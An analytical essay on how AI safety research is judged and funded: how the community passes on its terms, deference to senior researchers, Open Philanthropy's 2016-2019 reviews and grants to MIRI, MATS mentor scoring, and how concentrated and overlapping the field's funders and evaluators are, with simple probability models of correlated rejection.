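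Even if the two communities never wrote papers together, that wouldn't show that anyone had judged the other community's work unfairly. People write papers with colleagues who work on the same problem by similar methods, and the two communities' methods differ. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that 93.8% of safety papers used automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers, and that only about 1% of safety papers studied people. Safety authors also published 97.1% of their papers at machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A researcher who interviews people wrongly denied benefits by an algorithm may admire someone who trains probes but have no project they could work on together.

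Bias could have helped create the separation, for instance if safety organisations turned away applicants from ethics, but a co-authorship network contains no ratings that would show such bias. The network also treats AI safety as one group, so it can't show whether believers in one alignment agenda undervalue another.

The boundary of AI safety is partly a matter of language. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that counts any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. They argue that this definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. Under it, much of AI ethics would count as safety work, and an ethics researcher applying for a safety job would be changing their vocabulary more than their field.

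### How a community passes on its terms

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe how people learn to think and talk as members of the AI safety community. They examined four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Building the community and producing its research reinforce each other.

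Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates and takes a job building language models. They say this approximates a real path into the field. Such a student would pick up the community's vocabulary, a circle of friends and a view of AI risk from much the same sources. An evaluator could therefore be double counting if they treated the vocabulary, a referee they know and a shared view of AI risk as three separate signs of good judgment.

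Raters may treat community vocabulary as a sign of good judgment, but the study by Ahmed and colleagues didn't compare applicants' vocabulary with the ratings they received. Most disciplines have introductory books and favourite places to talk, and the study didn't examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, by choice, so it can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Ahmed later interviewed members of the community, and a talk announced by UC Santa Cruz (2025) was to present preliminary findings.

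Familiar language may affect judgments of research more where independent checks are rare. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie (2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*) found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but even the upper end of the margin of error puts the share of papers citing such a check at 28%.

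### Learning to think like senior researchers

Newcomers to AI safety often hear that they should learn how senior people see the field. In one version, they ask someone senior to rank their project ideas, much as in Olah's exercise, but they also notice which ideas excite people and try to absorb senior researchers' unstated views about which problems matter. The reasoning is that most early ideas are bad because newcomers don't know the existing work, misunderstand the field's goals or lack hands-on experience, and that senior people can correct these problems quickly.

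Critics reply that a few years of this can completely retrain someone's intuitions. A newcomer may arrive with an unusual question, find that nobody supervises work on it, and switch to a neighbouring question that somebody does supervise. If the first question was better, his taste has got worse. The critics cite quantum physics, where senior physicists discouraged students for decades from asking what the theory meant. They argue that the field could otherwise have discovered much of quantum information theory sooner. Defenders of the advice find this story too simple, and it's hard to know what those students would have discovered.

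The defenders are probably right that a senior researcher's idea usually beats a beginner's. But a field can gain more from one exceptional idea than it loses on many poor ones. Suppose every project suggested by a senior researcher is worth 1, while 95% of beginners' own ideas are worth nothing. Beginners should then follow their own ideas only if the remaining 5% are worth more than 20 each on average. This may be unlikely in an established field with reliable methods, but it is more plausible in a field as unsettled as alignment.

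The two sides are closer than they seem. Some defenders want newcomers to defer only about which project to do, and only while they are junior, and to form their own beliefs about the field. Some critics also advise learning from people with better taste, provided the newcomer chooses them carefully. But that choice is hard for someone who can't yet tell which senior people have good taste.

The advice also makes candidates harder to assess. A candidate who has spent two years absorbing his mentor's worldview will use her terms, rank problems as she does and anticipate her objections, even if he couldn't have reached any of her conclusions himself. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 conversations with experts, asked participants to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others. A mentor could ask a candidate to do the same, but by then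 he may sincerely believe her views are his own.

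## Separating the quality of the work from the worldview behind it

An evaluator who thinks a project rests on a false belief about AI can still ask how good the project would be if the belief were true. To answer, she needs to judge five parts of a research programme separately:

1. Its premises about AI, such as how developers will build very capable systems and what will go wrong with them.
2. The step from premises to agenda. Someone can be right about a danger and wrong about which research would reduce it.
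3. The choice of problem within the agenda.
4. Execution, including whether the proofs are correct and the experiments have proper controls.
5. The reading of the results, especially how far they apply to systems nobody has built yet.

A reviewer's worldview matters most when they judge the premises of a piece of research and whether the agenda follows from them. It matters least when they judge execution, since a mathematician with no opinion about AI can find a gap in a proof.

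### A theorem prover and an image classifier

An operating system that can rewrite its own code might be required never to overwrite a certain file. Before installing a new version, it would have to prove that the new version will leave the file alone, and the new version would have to check its own successor in the same way. This is difficult because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logical system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so a program can't simply assume that whatever its successor proves in the same logic is true. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built the logical machinery for a partial solution, which MIRI counted among its best recent work. A version that can survive *n* replacements checks a successor that can survive *n* − 1, and each additional replacement requires assuming that one more enormous infinite set exists.

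Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman described their experiment with image classifiers in emails that Nate Soares reprinted in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). The classifier learns from pictures of faces with words written on them. The expression and the word always match in the labelled pictures, so the labels don't show which of the two the classifier should use. Some of the unlabelled pictures pair an expression with a word that doesn't match it. Armstrong and Gorman want the classifier to detect that either feature could explain the labels and to keep both possibilities open. It might then request a label from a person for a smiling face with "SAD" written on it.

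| Part | Theorem prover | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Making advanced AI safe requires understanding its reasoning in principle | AI systems learn simple stand-ins for what people want, and these fail in new situations |
| Step to agenda | Idealised logical systems are a good place to gain that understanding | Methods for small systems can grow along with AI |
| Choice of problem | How a program can trust its successors' proofs | Two features that match in training and later come apart |
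| Execution | Whether the proofs and code are correct | Whether the classifier finds both features |
| Reading of results | Whether they apply to systems that don't reason by proof | Whether they apply to systems far more capable than a classifier |

A reviewer can easily get the first row wrong. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI expected robust AI to reason in a way similar to logic. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, replied that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be logic-based, and that MIRI used logic because it was the simplest setting for studying how a reasoner should handle questions it can't fully work out. An evaluator who marks down such work for assuming that future AI will prove theorems is penalizing the applicant for a belief they don't hold.

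The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* justifies its focus on theory by arguing that an AI system has to behave as intended even in situations its programmers never imagined, and that its designers need theoretical knowledge to achieve that. Someone could accept the requirement about behavior and still think that running many experiments is a better way to meet it.

### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's papers

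Open Philanthropy came close to using this breakdown in 2016, when it considered a grant to MIRI, where Soares was then executive director. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months, all from its theoretical "Agent Foundations" agenda. According to Open Philanthropy, the outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Four of its own technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, also reviewed papers. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

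Before anyone had read the papers, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, divided the questions between the outside reviewers and the advisers. He wanted the reviewers to assess the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their significance for understanding reasoning, but not for reducing AI risk. The advisers were to judge how much progress the papers made on MIRI's agenda, whatever the advisers thought of that agenda, and how much it would help with AI risk to have more results like these.

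Beckstead also asked Soares to predict the verdicts. The table shows the chance Soares gave to a verdict of "good" on two of the papers.

| Paper | Outside reviewers | Advisers, on progress with MIRI's agenda | Advisers, on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem prover | 10% | 50% | 15% |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 45% | 20% |

So Soares expected advisers to think much better of the same paper when they set aside their doubts about the agenda, and for the theorem prover paper they did. The review form in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) had separate questions on whether the obstacle MIRI was tackling was real and how much the paper would help if it was. One adviser doubted that the obstacle was real but said that if it was, the paper was a meaningful step forward. Another thought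 the problem probably doesn't arise in our world, but found the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew.

The two advisers still reached different overall verdicts. The more sceptical one rated the work less promising than usual for safety research. The other rated it fairly typical, because its assumptions were somewhat less plausible than those behind other safety work but its relevance was much clearer if they held. Clearer relevance can make up for less plausible assumptions. For example, a project with a 20% chance that its assumptions are true and a value of 10 if they are has the same expected value as one with a 40% chance and a value of 5.

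The outside reviewer was more enthusiastic than Soares had expected, and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Soares was too optimistic about another paper, on learning from feedback that arrives after unlimited delays. He had written that serious technical flaws would surprise him, but a reviewer found gaps in the proof of its main theorem and thought fixing them would take considerable effort. Finding and fixing these gaps did not require a view on AI risk. Soares conceded that the proof was a bit lax, and MIRI published clarifications.

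### When the premises come back in

"Inductive Coherence" was harder to review on its own terms. It proposes a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to settle, such as whether the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7. One professor complained that the method would be hopelessly slow and wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". This criticism is a judgment of taste, and it partly applies the wrong standard. Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for a practical algorithm, since the existing ideal theories of reasoning can't be computed at all.

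The professor also had better objections. The paper gave no reason why its chosen properties were the right ones, and probably nobody could tell at any given moment how close the method was to its final answer. Even someone who fully shared MIRI's premises should worry about both.

Even when asked to assume that the obstacle was real, an adviser thought the paper did little to overcome it. The paper mostly concerned what a system would eventually conclude, while the adviser wanted to know whether a particular system was behaving reasonably now. The adviser's example of good research was a fix for overconfidence in Q-learning, a popular method by which AI systems learn from trial and error. Soares suspected that the underlying disagreement was about whether basic research could change how people build AI, and whether it needed to. If so, the adviser's general expectations about AI had influenced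 the answer, even though it was supposed to be independent of them.

Soares thought two disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers'. He was more pessimistic than they were about aligning AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and more optimistic that basic research could affect which kind of powerful AI came first. These were disagreements about premises, which further proofs about logic would not have settled.

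### Why the funder paid, and then paid more

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It also concluded that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research the funder might support. The advisers agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if developers reached transformative AI within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. Open Philanthropy called its verdict on the agenda particularly tentative.

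The funder decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, and gave it $500,000 for one year instead. Several of the reasons for making the grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth long before most people took an interest in it, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Other reasons were a hedge against the funder's own worldview being wrong. It thought that few people were qualified to judge the work, that MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard approaches, and that the field could benefit from having someone study how those approaches might fail.

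The advisers weren't neutral about agendas. MIRI (2016) noted, without alleging bias, that all four had recently co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out problems closer to mainstream machine learning. Christiano was the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might be because he had thought about the subject longest and understood it better. He had also collaborated with MIRI, so he may have shared more of its outlook. Viewpoint bias is a less convincing explanation for the low ratings of MIRI's progress, because most of the outside academics were also unimpressed and MIRI called the criticisms reasonable. The finding about the agenda relied much more on the advisers and staff than on the outside academics.

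A year later the funder gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and the increase depended on other donors supplying the rest, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). On balance the advisers' views still left the funder sceptical of the research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). But an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety had since written a very positive review of "logical induction", a newer MIRI result. The funder had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

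Logical induction grew out of "Inductive Coherence" and the paper on delayed feedback. Soares had said that neither paper was compelling alone and that the interesting question was how to combine them. Logical induction therefore supports MIRI's choice of problems, which the reviewers of the separate papers had found hard to appreciate. It is much weaker evidence that the agenda would make AI safer, since even a beautiful theory of mathematical uncertainty might never apply to a neural network.

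Open Philanthropy claimed only that the case for a "nontrivial chance" of extremely valuable research had become more robust. Even this claim relies heavily on one person's opinion. If every qualified researcher has a 10% chance of loving a mediocre result, a funder that consults ten of them has a 65% chance of finding at least one admirer. Open Philanthropy had looked for such a person before without success, but it didn't publish how many people it had asked.

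One member of the funder's staff quantified the remaining doubts that year, giving a 20% chance that this kind of theory, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI if they had little other alignment research to draw on. He lowered this to about 10% to account for other promising approaches. He still wanted to fund some of this work, partly because hardly anyone else would. Because he gave both estimates, a reader who disagrees about the alternatives can keep the 20% and change the rest.

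It is harder to separate the quality of the work from the worldview behind it in the grants themselves. In 2017, Open Philanthropy also counted MIRI's "value alignment with us" in its favour, and never said how much weight this had compared with the technical work. In 2019 it added about $2.65 million over two years, seeing much the same pros and cons. It says that this time a committee's combined judgments determined the amount.

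### Soares's complaint about everyone else

Soares expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly carry over to many new areas while its good behaviour doesn't. In 2022 he went through about a dozen plans by other researchers for making AI safe and asked whether each would deal with this if it worked. He thought most wouldn't, because the researchers were studying something else, assuming the problem away or trying to get round it.

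Soares admired John Wentworth's research agenda even though he didn't expect it to succeed. Wentworth was investigating whether different minds naturally arrive at the same basic concepts, which might let people understand an alien AI's thoughts. Soares doubted the central hypothesis, but he cheered the agenda because it would solve a large part of the alignment problem "if it succeeded by its own lights". He wrote that a hundred fairly independent agendas of this kind, all of which he doubted, would start to make him hopeful.

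He was less impressed by the image classifiers. He thought that asking people about ambiguous pictures was a sensible precaution, but he couldn't see how it would help anyone direct a system after a sharp left turn. Armstrong replied that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could for now, and that practical experiments were already producing better theory. They disagreed about whether the agenda followed from its premises and how far the results would generalize, but neither questioned how well the classifier worked.

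Soares judged each plan by whether it would solve the problem he considers central, the sharp left turn, which isn't quite the same as judging the plan on its own premises. Some researchers replied that they thought a sharp left turn unlikely and were trying to make AI safe in the futures they did expect. Others said he had misdescribed their plans. He had warned readers that this was likely, because he had written most of the researchers' lines in the dialogues himself and shown only a few of the dialogues to the people they portrayed.

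One alignment researcher complained more broadly that people around MIRI treated nearly all work outside mathematics and decision theory as worthless. He said he had mentored three people who thought they needed advanced mathematics to do anything useful in alignment. Defenders of MIRI answered that its leaders had praised some experimental work and considered the whole field's progress, including their own, tiny compared with the size of the problem. The critic then accepted that he had heard "worthless and insincere" when they meant something closer to "interesting, but not enough to save us". Others thought his impression was understandable, given what MIRI had published.

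A mentor who says a project is "not enough to save us" is relying on a forecast, and may still think the project was well executed. A newcomer who hears this as "worthless" may take it as a verdict on them as a researcher and give up the project.

### Four scores for MATS fellows

MATS mentors already score their fellows separately on four criteria. Domain skill and research execution are mostly about ability, while mission alignment is mostly about values and worldview. AI safety knowledge is in between, because a mentor's own views affect which ideas she thinks a fellow should know. None of the four scores covers a fellow's choice of premises or problem.

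MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses the mean of the four scores as its main measure of performance, which discards most of the benefit of asking for them separately. A fellow who scores 9 for both kinds of skill and 5 for both knowledge and mission alignment averages 7, and so does a fellow with those scores reversed.

Figures in the 2026 analysis that found a single factor behind most of the variation suggest that mentors may be giving two general impressions, although the analysis concludes that they give only one. If the scores reflected one impression plus unrelated errors, the other three components of the variation would be about equal, at 10% to 13% each. Instead, the next largest accounts for 21% to 23% in every cohort, and the last two for only 4% to 11%.

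Suppose instead that the scores come in two pairs, with a correlation of *w* within each pair and *b* between them. The four components then have shares of

(1 + w + 2b)/4, (1 + w − 2b)/4, (1 − w)/4 and (1 − w)/4

With w = 0.76 and b = 0.44, the shares are 66%, 22%, 6% and 6%. For a cohort of 106 fellows, MATS found 66%, 22%, 7% and 5%. The published figures don't show which scores pair up, but the obvious guess is that domain skill goes with execution and safety knowledge with mission alignment. If so, mentors partly distinguish how well someone works from how they see the field. The two pairs would still be correlated with each other, so a halo effect remains possible.

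The unsigned analysis deserves some caution. MATS's overview describes one data problem as "saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI assistant did some of the work. The conclusions also don't always match the tables. For example, the conclusions list the second component at 10% to 15%, but the table shows more than 20%.

Ryan Kidd of MATS says a growing number of mentors care mainly about research execution, usually in machine learning, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. He approves of this and says many technical mentors think people can learn strategy and taste on the job. But one mentor found most of the projects at a recent MATS showcase rather shallow, and began choosing fellows who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking. Kidd expects demand for strategic knowledge to recover somewhat as AI takes over more of the experimental work.

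A mentor who cares only about execution has less reason to mark down a fellow for disagreeing with her. But her assumptions have already determined what her stream works on, and MATS picks mentors partly by its advisers' ratings, as *MATS mentor selection* describes. She also gives little credit to a fellow who would have chosen a better problem.

### Whether good premises are part of taste

Many senior researchers would object that choosing the right premises is the most important part of taste. A doctor who measured the four humours with great care in 1900 would have shown terrible judgment, however well he did the work. On this view, an evaluator who sets premises aside ignores what she most needs to know and rewards careful work that can't matter.

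The objection is right that premises count, but that doesn't mean they should be folded into a single score. Suppose two evaluators agree that the theorem prover would be worth 8 out of 10 if its premises were true, but one gives the premises a 10% chance and the other 50%. If each reports only the expected value, the funder sees a 0.8 and a 4 and may conclude that they disagree about the quality of the work. If each reports the score and the probability separately, the funder can see that they agree about the work and can ask other people about the premises. The funder can also give their shared score of 8 only as much weight as the evidence supports, as it should with any other agreement.

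Separate scores are also fairer to junior researchers, who often work from their supervisor's premises. If a fellow changes his mind about how AI will develop, he can take his skill in designing experiments to a new agenda. His reasons for holding a premise reveal more about his taste than the premise itself does, especially if he can name evidence that would change his mind.

Scoring work on its own premises has limits. People who reject a premise may not know what would count as progress under it, and Soares expected some of the advisers to feel uncomfortable answering that question. A high score also isn't enough to justify funding a project, because someone could do careful work on an absurd assumption.

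One answer is to fund research based on a range of premises, provided each is plausible. A comment on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes an argument that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the possible "reasonable assumptions", and that MIRI's is useful because no other group shares its combination of them. Somebody still has to decide which assumptions are reasonable, but that is easier to judge fairly than whether they are true. The adviser who doubted the theorem prover's premises did judge them fairly. Before giving reasons to doubt the obstacle, the adviser wrote that there was room for legitimate disagreement, and that anyone who thought the case open-and-shut had probably not engaged seriously with the argument for it.

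## What happens when a few funders assess most applicants

Researchers rejected for their dissenting views benefit from applying elsewhere only if another funder has money and different views. In AI safety, one funder provides more than half of the money, and several of the others share donors and evaluators.

### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $409 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is a platform where people publicly post funding proposals. The bulletin, last updated on 1 November, gives figures for thirteen funders, including Manifund.

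| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Mostly on set topics |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Yes |
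| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | No |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10M | Yes |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Yes |

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the total across the rows in 2025 and 54% in 2026. It gave nearly seven times as much as the next-largest funder in 2025, and expects to give four times as much as the next-largest in 2026.

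These shares are rough. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, which would lower its share to 69%. Manifund's higher figure combines two public lists of grants, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. In March, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, but by September the funder was on track to commit over $1 billion. One of its job pages gives about the same figure for AI and biosecurity together.

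The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and the foundation hasn't published a list of recipients. If it makes only the $130 million in grants it was finalising in June, Coefficient's share rises to 58%. Some money is also counted twice, because Coefficient funds BlueDot, which makes its own grants. Manifund doesn't expect this to change the overall picture much.

The six funds that take general applications account for only about 8% of the money expected in 2026. Coefficient also accepts proposals, mostly under calls on set topics, but usually finds its grantees through its own research. A newcomer who wants $20,000 to try out a project therefore depends less on Coefficient than its 54% share suggests. BlueDot alone has made 1,276 grants, nearly all of them this year, totalling $9.15 million. An organisation that needs $5 million a year has far fewer possible funders.

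### Separate funds, shared people

Some of the thirteen funders share donors, so together they provide fewer than thirteen independent opinions. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original donor, provided the rest. Moskovitz and Tallinn also contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors can follow the recommendations of evaluators they trust.

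The funders' evaluators also overlap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and its 2025 counterpart name most of the fund's evaluators for those years, three of whom are now among Lightcone's fifteen.

| Person | Roles |
|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Donor to Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons |
| Jaan Tallinn | Donor to SFF and Lightcone Commons |
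| Zvi Mowshowitz | Evaluator for SFF (2024 and 2025) and Lightcone Commons |
| Nate Soares | Evaluator for SFF (2025) and Lightcone Commons |
| Scott Alexander | Evaluator for SFF (2024) and Lightcone Commons |
| Lowe Lundin | Head of the Transformative AI Fund, evaluator for Lightcone Commons |
| JueYan Zhang | Head of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, adviser to Schmidt Sciences |

Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences have also backed the same smaller fund, which four AI companies helped set up, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

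Coefficient's opinions affect grants made by other funders. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that its staff are advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grantmaking teams. The two figures may use different definitions, but Coefficient probably employs most of the field's full-time grantmakers.

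Grantees can advise funders too. Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF were main supporters of the research organisation FAR.AI in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. In 2026, SFF's organisers invited FAR.AI onto a panel of nine organisations that comment on disputed grants but can't approve or veto them.

These funders may still think differently from one another. Moskovitz's money goes through Coefficient's staff in one case and SFF's evaluators in another, and Muehlhauser says he knows things about some of SFF's grantees that make him pessimistic about them. Habryka describes Tallinn's giving as very intellectually diverse, because Tallinn recruits people with quite different perspectives and gives them a lot of freedom (*Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Tallinn's past grants range from AI safety research to a campaign for the legal rights of rivers.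 SFF also has separate evaluators for projects that promote freedom or fairness (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *S-Process Tracks*, 2026).

SFF gives unusual applicants another chance through about 40 "speculators", who can each approve quick grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. A speculator's grant also guarantees that the application is eligible for the main round, so an applicant with an unpopular agenda needs to convince only one speculator to qualify.

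Other funders widen the range of topics. Macroscopic pays for work on the welfare of AI systems and on cooperation between them. Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe and has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. The Berlin-based GTR AI Safety Fund backs individuals at any career stage, including people who study how AI could concentrate power or gradually change human behaviour. Schmidt Sciences mostly funds academics. Outside the main thirteen, ILIAD pays for foundational alignment research, including work by people without university posts.

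### Five chances or one

How much the overlap matters depends on whether funders make the same mistakes. If each of five funders wrongly rejects a good applicant 40% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five reject her with probability

0.4⁵ ≈ 1%

If all five make identical decisions, the probability is 40%, and applying to the last four is a waste of her time.

Real funders are presumably somewhere in between. Suppose that a quarter of good applicants hold an unpopular view of alignment. Each funder rejects these applicants 85% of the time and other good applicants 25% of the time, which still averages 40%. Apart from this shared preference, the funders decide independently. The chance that all five reject a good applicant is now

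0.25 × 0.85⁵ + 0.75 × 0.25⁵ ≈ 11%

By this measure, the five funders give applicants about as much protection as two or three independent ones would. But this is an average, and the risk is much higher for good applicants with unpopular views. They have a 44% chance of being rejected by all five funders, compared with 0.1% for good applicants with popular views.

Any two of these funders would show only modest agreement about good applicants, with a correlation of 0.28. So the low agreement between researchers in tests such as TASTE doesn't rule out a preference that shuts some people out almost everywhere. Noise can also help an applicant, because if funders' mistakes were pure noise, she could overcome them by applying often enough.

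Lightcone Commons could make evaluators' mistakes more or less correlated. It imported applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and the funding site grantmaking.ai, so each application reaches more evaluators. But evaluators can see one another's rankings by default, and Lane and colleagues found that reviewers who see other people's scores adjust their own towards them. Lightcone encourages evaluators to debate their differences, which may correct errors as well as spread them.

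### When everyone trusts the best judge

Donors may sensibly follow the evaluator with the best record, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how a similar choice can go wrong when several employers rely on the same algorithm.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's basic model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, choosing in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either a shared algorithm or its own evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, and hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, the two firms together can hire worse people when both use the algorithm than when neither does, even though the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's evaluators and each firm does better by using it whatever the other firm does.

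Suppose, for example, that two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are equally spaced in quality. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely for the firms' own evaluators and 0.46 times as likely for the algorithm. The evaluators therefore put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm. But when both use it, the best candidate goes without a job 12.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% when both rely on their own evaluators. If the algorithm wrongly puts her last, neither firm hires her, whereas a second set of evaluators might have ranked her higher.

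The loss in this model is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. Funders also differ from the model's firms because two funders can split the cost of one project. But the same problem could arise if every donor followed one highly respected evaluator. Each donor might choose better than they would have alone, while the donors as a group passed over more good people.

### How a preference could feed on itself

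A shared preference among funders could also grow over time. Applicants might adapt to a funder's views, the successful ones might become evaluators, and the rejected agendas would produce no results that could change anyone's mind. There is some evidence for each step, but not for how strong the whole cycle is.

Funders tell applicants what work they want to fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes Tallinn's priorities as guidance for applicants. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical research listed priority directions. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the call helped it more than triple its giving in that area, from $46 million to $157 million. Coefficient now also looks for gaps in the field and recruits founders to fill them, so some projects begin with the funder. In the letter, Berger warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks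 it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors.

An adviser to wealthy donors recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. At least some grantees therefore anticipate the funder's opinion, but this account doesn't show how often they change their research rather than just describe it differently.

Some funded people do become evaluators. Soares was running MIRI when Open Philanthropy gave it money, and has since assessed grants for both SFF and Lightcone Commons. But he disagreed with his funder about which research mattered, so he probably widened the range of views among evaluators. MATS was a side project by a few students when Coefficient gave it its first $250,000 in 2019. It reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety. Its mentors have varied agendas, and nobody has shown that its alumni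 share Coefficient's views. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that Coefficient is its main funder. Coefficient may therefore influence who enters the field, but the funding is not evidence that it dictates the advice.

The last step is close to a matter of logic, because a funder can't observe the results of research that nobody funded. Muehlhauser lists more than a decade of watching what Coefficient's grants did or didn't achieve as one of the advantages of working there. Coefficient can also learn from a rejected applicant's work if another funder backs it. It remains a conjecture that good agendas have died because no funder believed in them, and it would be hard to test because those agendas produced no results to examine.

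To see which step matters most, consider a simple model in which 30% of good applicants and 30% of evaluators hold a minority view. Evaluators accept 20% of the applicants who agree with them and 10% of those who don't, and each round's grantees become the next round's evaluators. The table shows the share of grantees with the minority view.

| Who applies | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
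|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% with the minority view every time | 25% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Same mix as the previous round's grantees | 25% | 19% | 13% | 8% |

If people with the minority view keep applying, their share of the grants soon stops falling. If they give up or change their minds when they see who gets funded, the view nearly disappears. In this model, the greater danger is that people don't apply. But some who switch may have good reasons, and a bad agenda ought to lose supporters.

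### The case for several large funders

Supporters of more competition argue that two funders the size of Coefficient would be better than one twice as big. They compare the current funding market to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Many grantees could not replace Coefficient as their main funder, so one programme officer's uncertain judgment can decide whether an organisation survives. Programme officers have blind spots, and a single funder may find it harder to hedge against its own mistakes than separate organisations would.

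The supporters also worry that a funder could collapse or be caught in a scandal. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in 2022, its foundation failed with it, and many people in the field lost their funding. Having more funders wouldn't fully remove this risk if their money depended on the same industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of money invested in AI. If so, a crash in AI could leave several funders short of money at once, even if their views differed.

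Coefficient is one funder, but Berger says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and funds a range of approaches. However, according to its September post, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This speeds up decisions and may help an applicant with unusual views if her grantmaker shares them, but otherwise her application may never reach a colleague who does.

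New money could create rivals to Coefficient. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. If they set up separate foundations with their own evaluators, applicants will have more independent chances of getting funded. But if they mostly ask Coefficient for advice, its views will matter as much as before, even though its share of the money will fall.

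### When one enthusiast is enough

When funders decide independently, bad projects are also more likely to get funded. If several people can each act alone, the one who most overestimates an action's benefits is the one who takes it, a problem Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called the unilateralist's curse. A project that would speed up dangerous AI capabilities needs only one funder who thinks it is safe.

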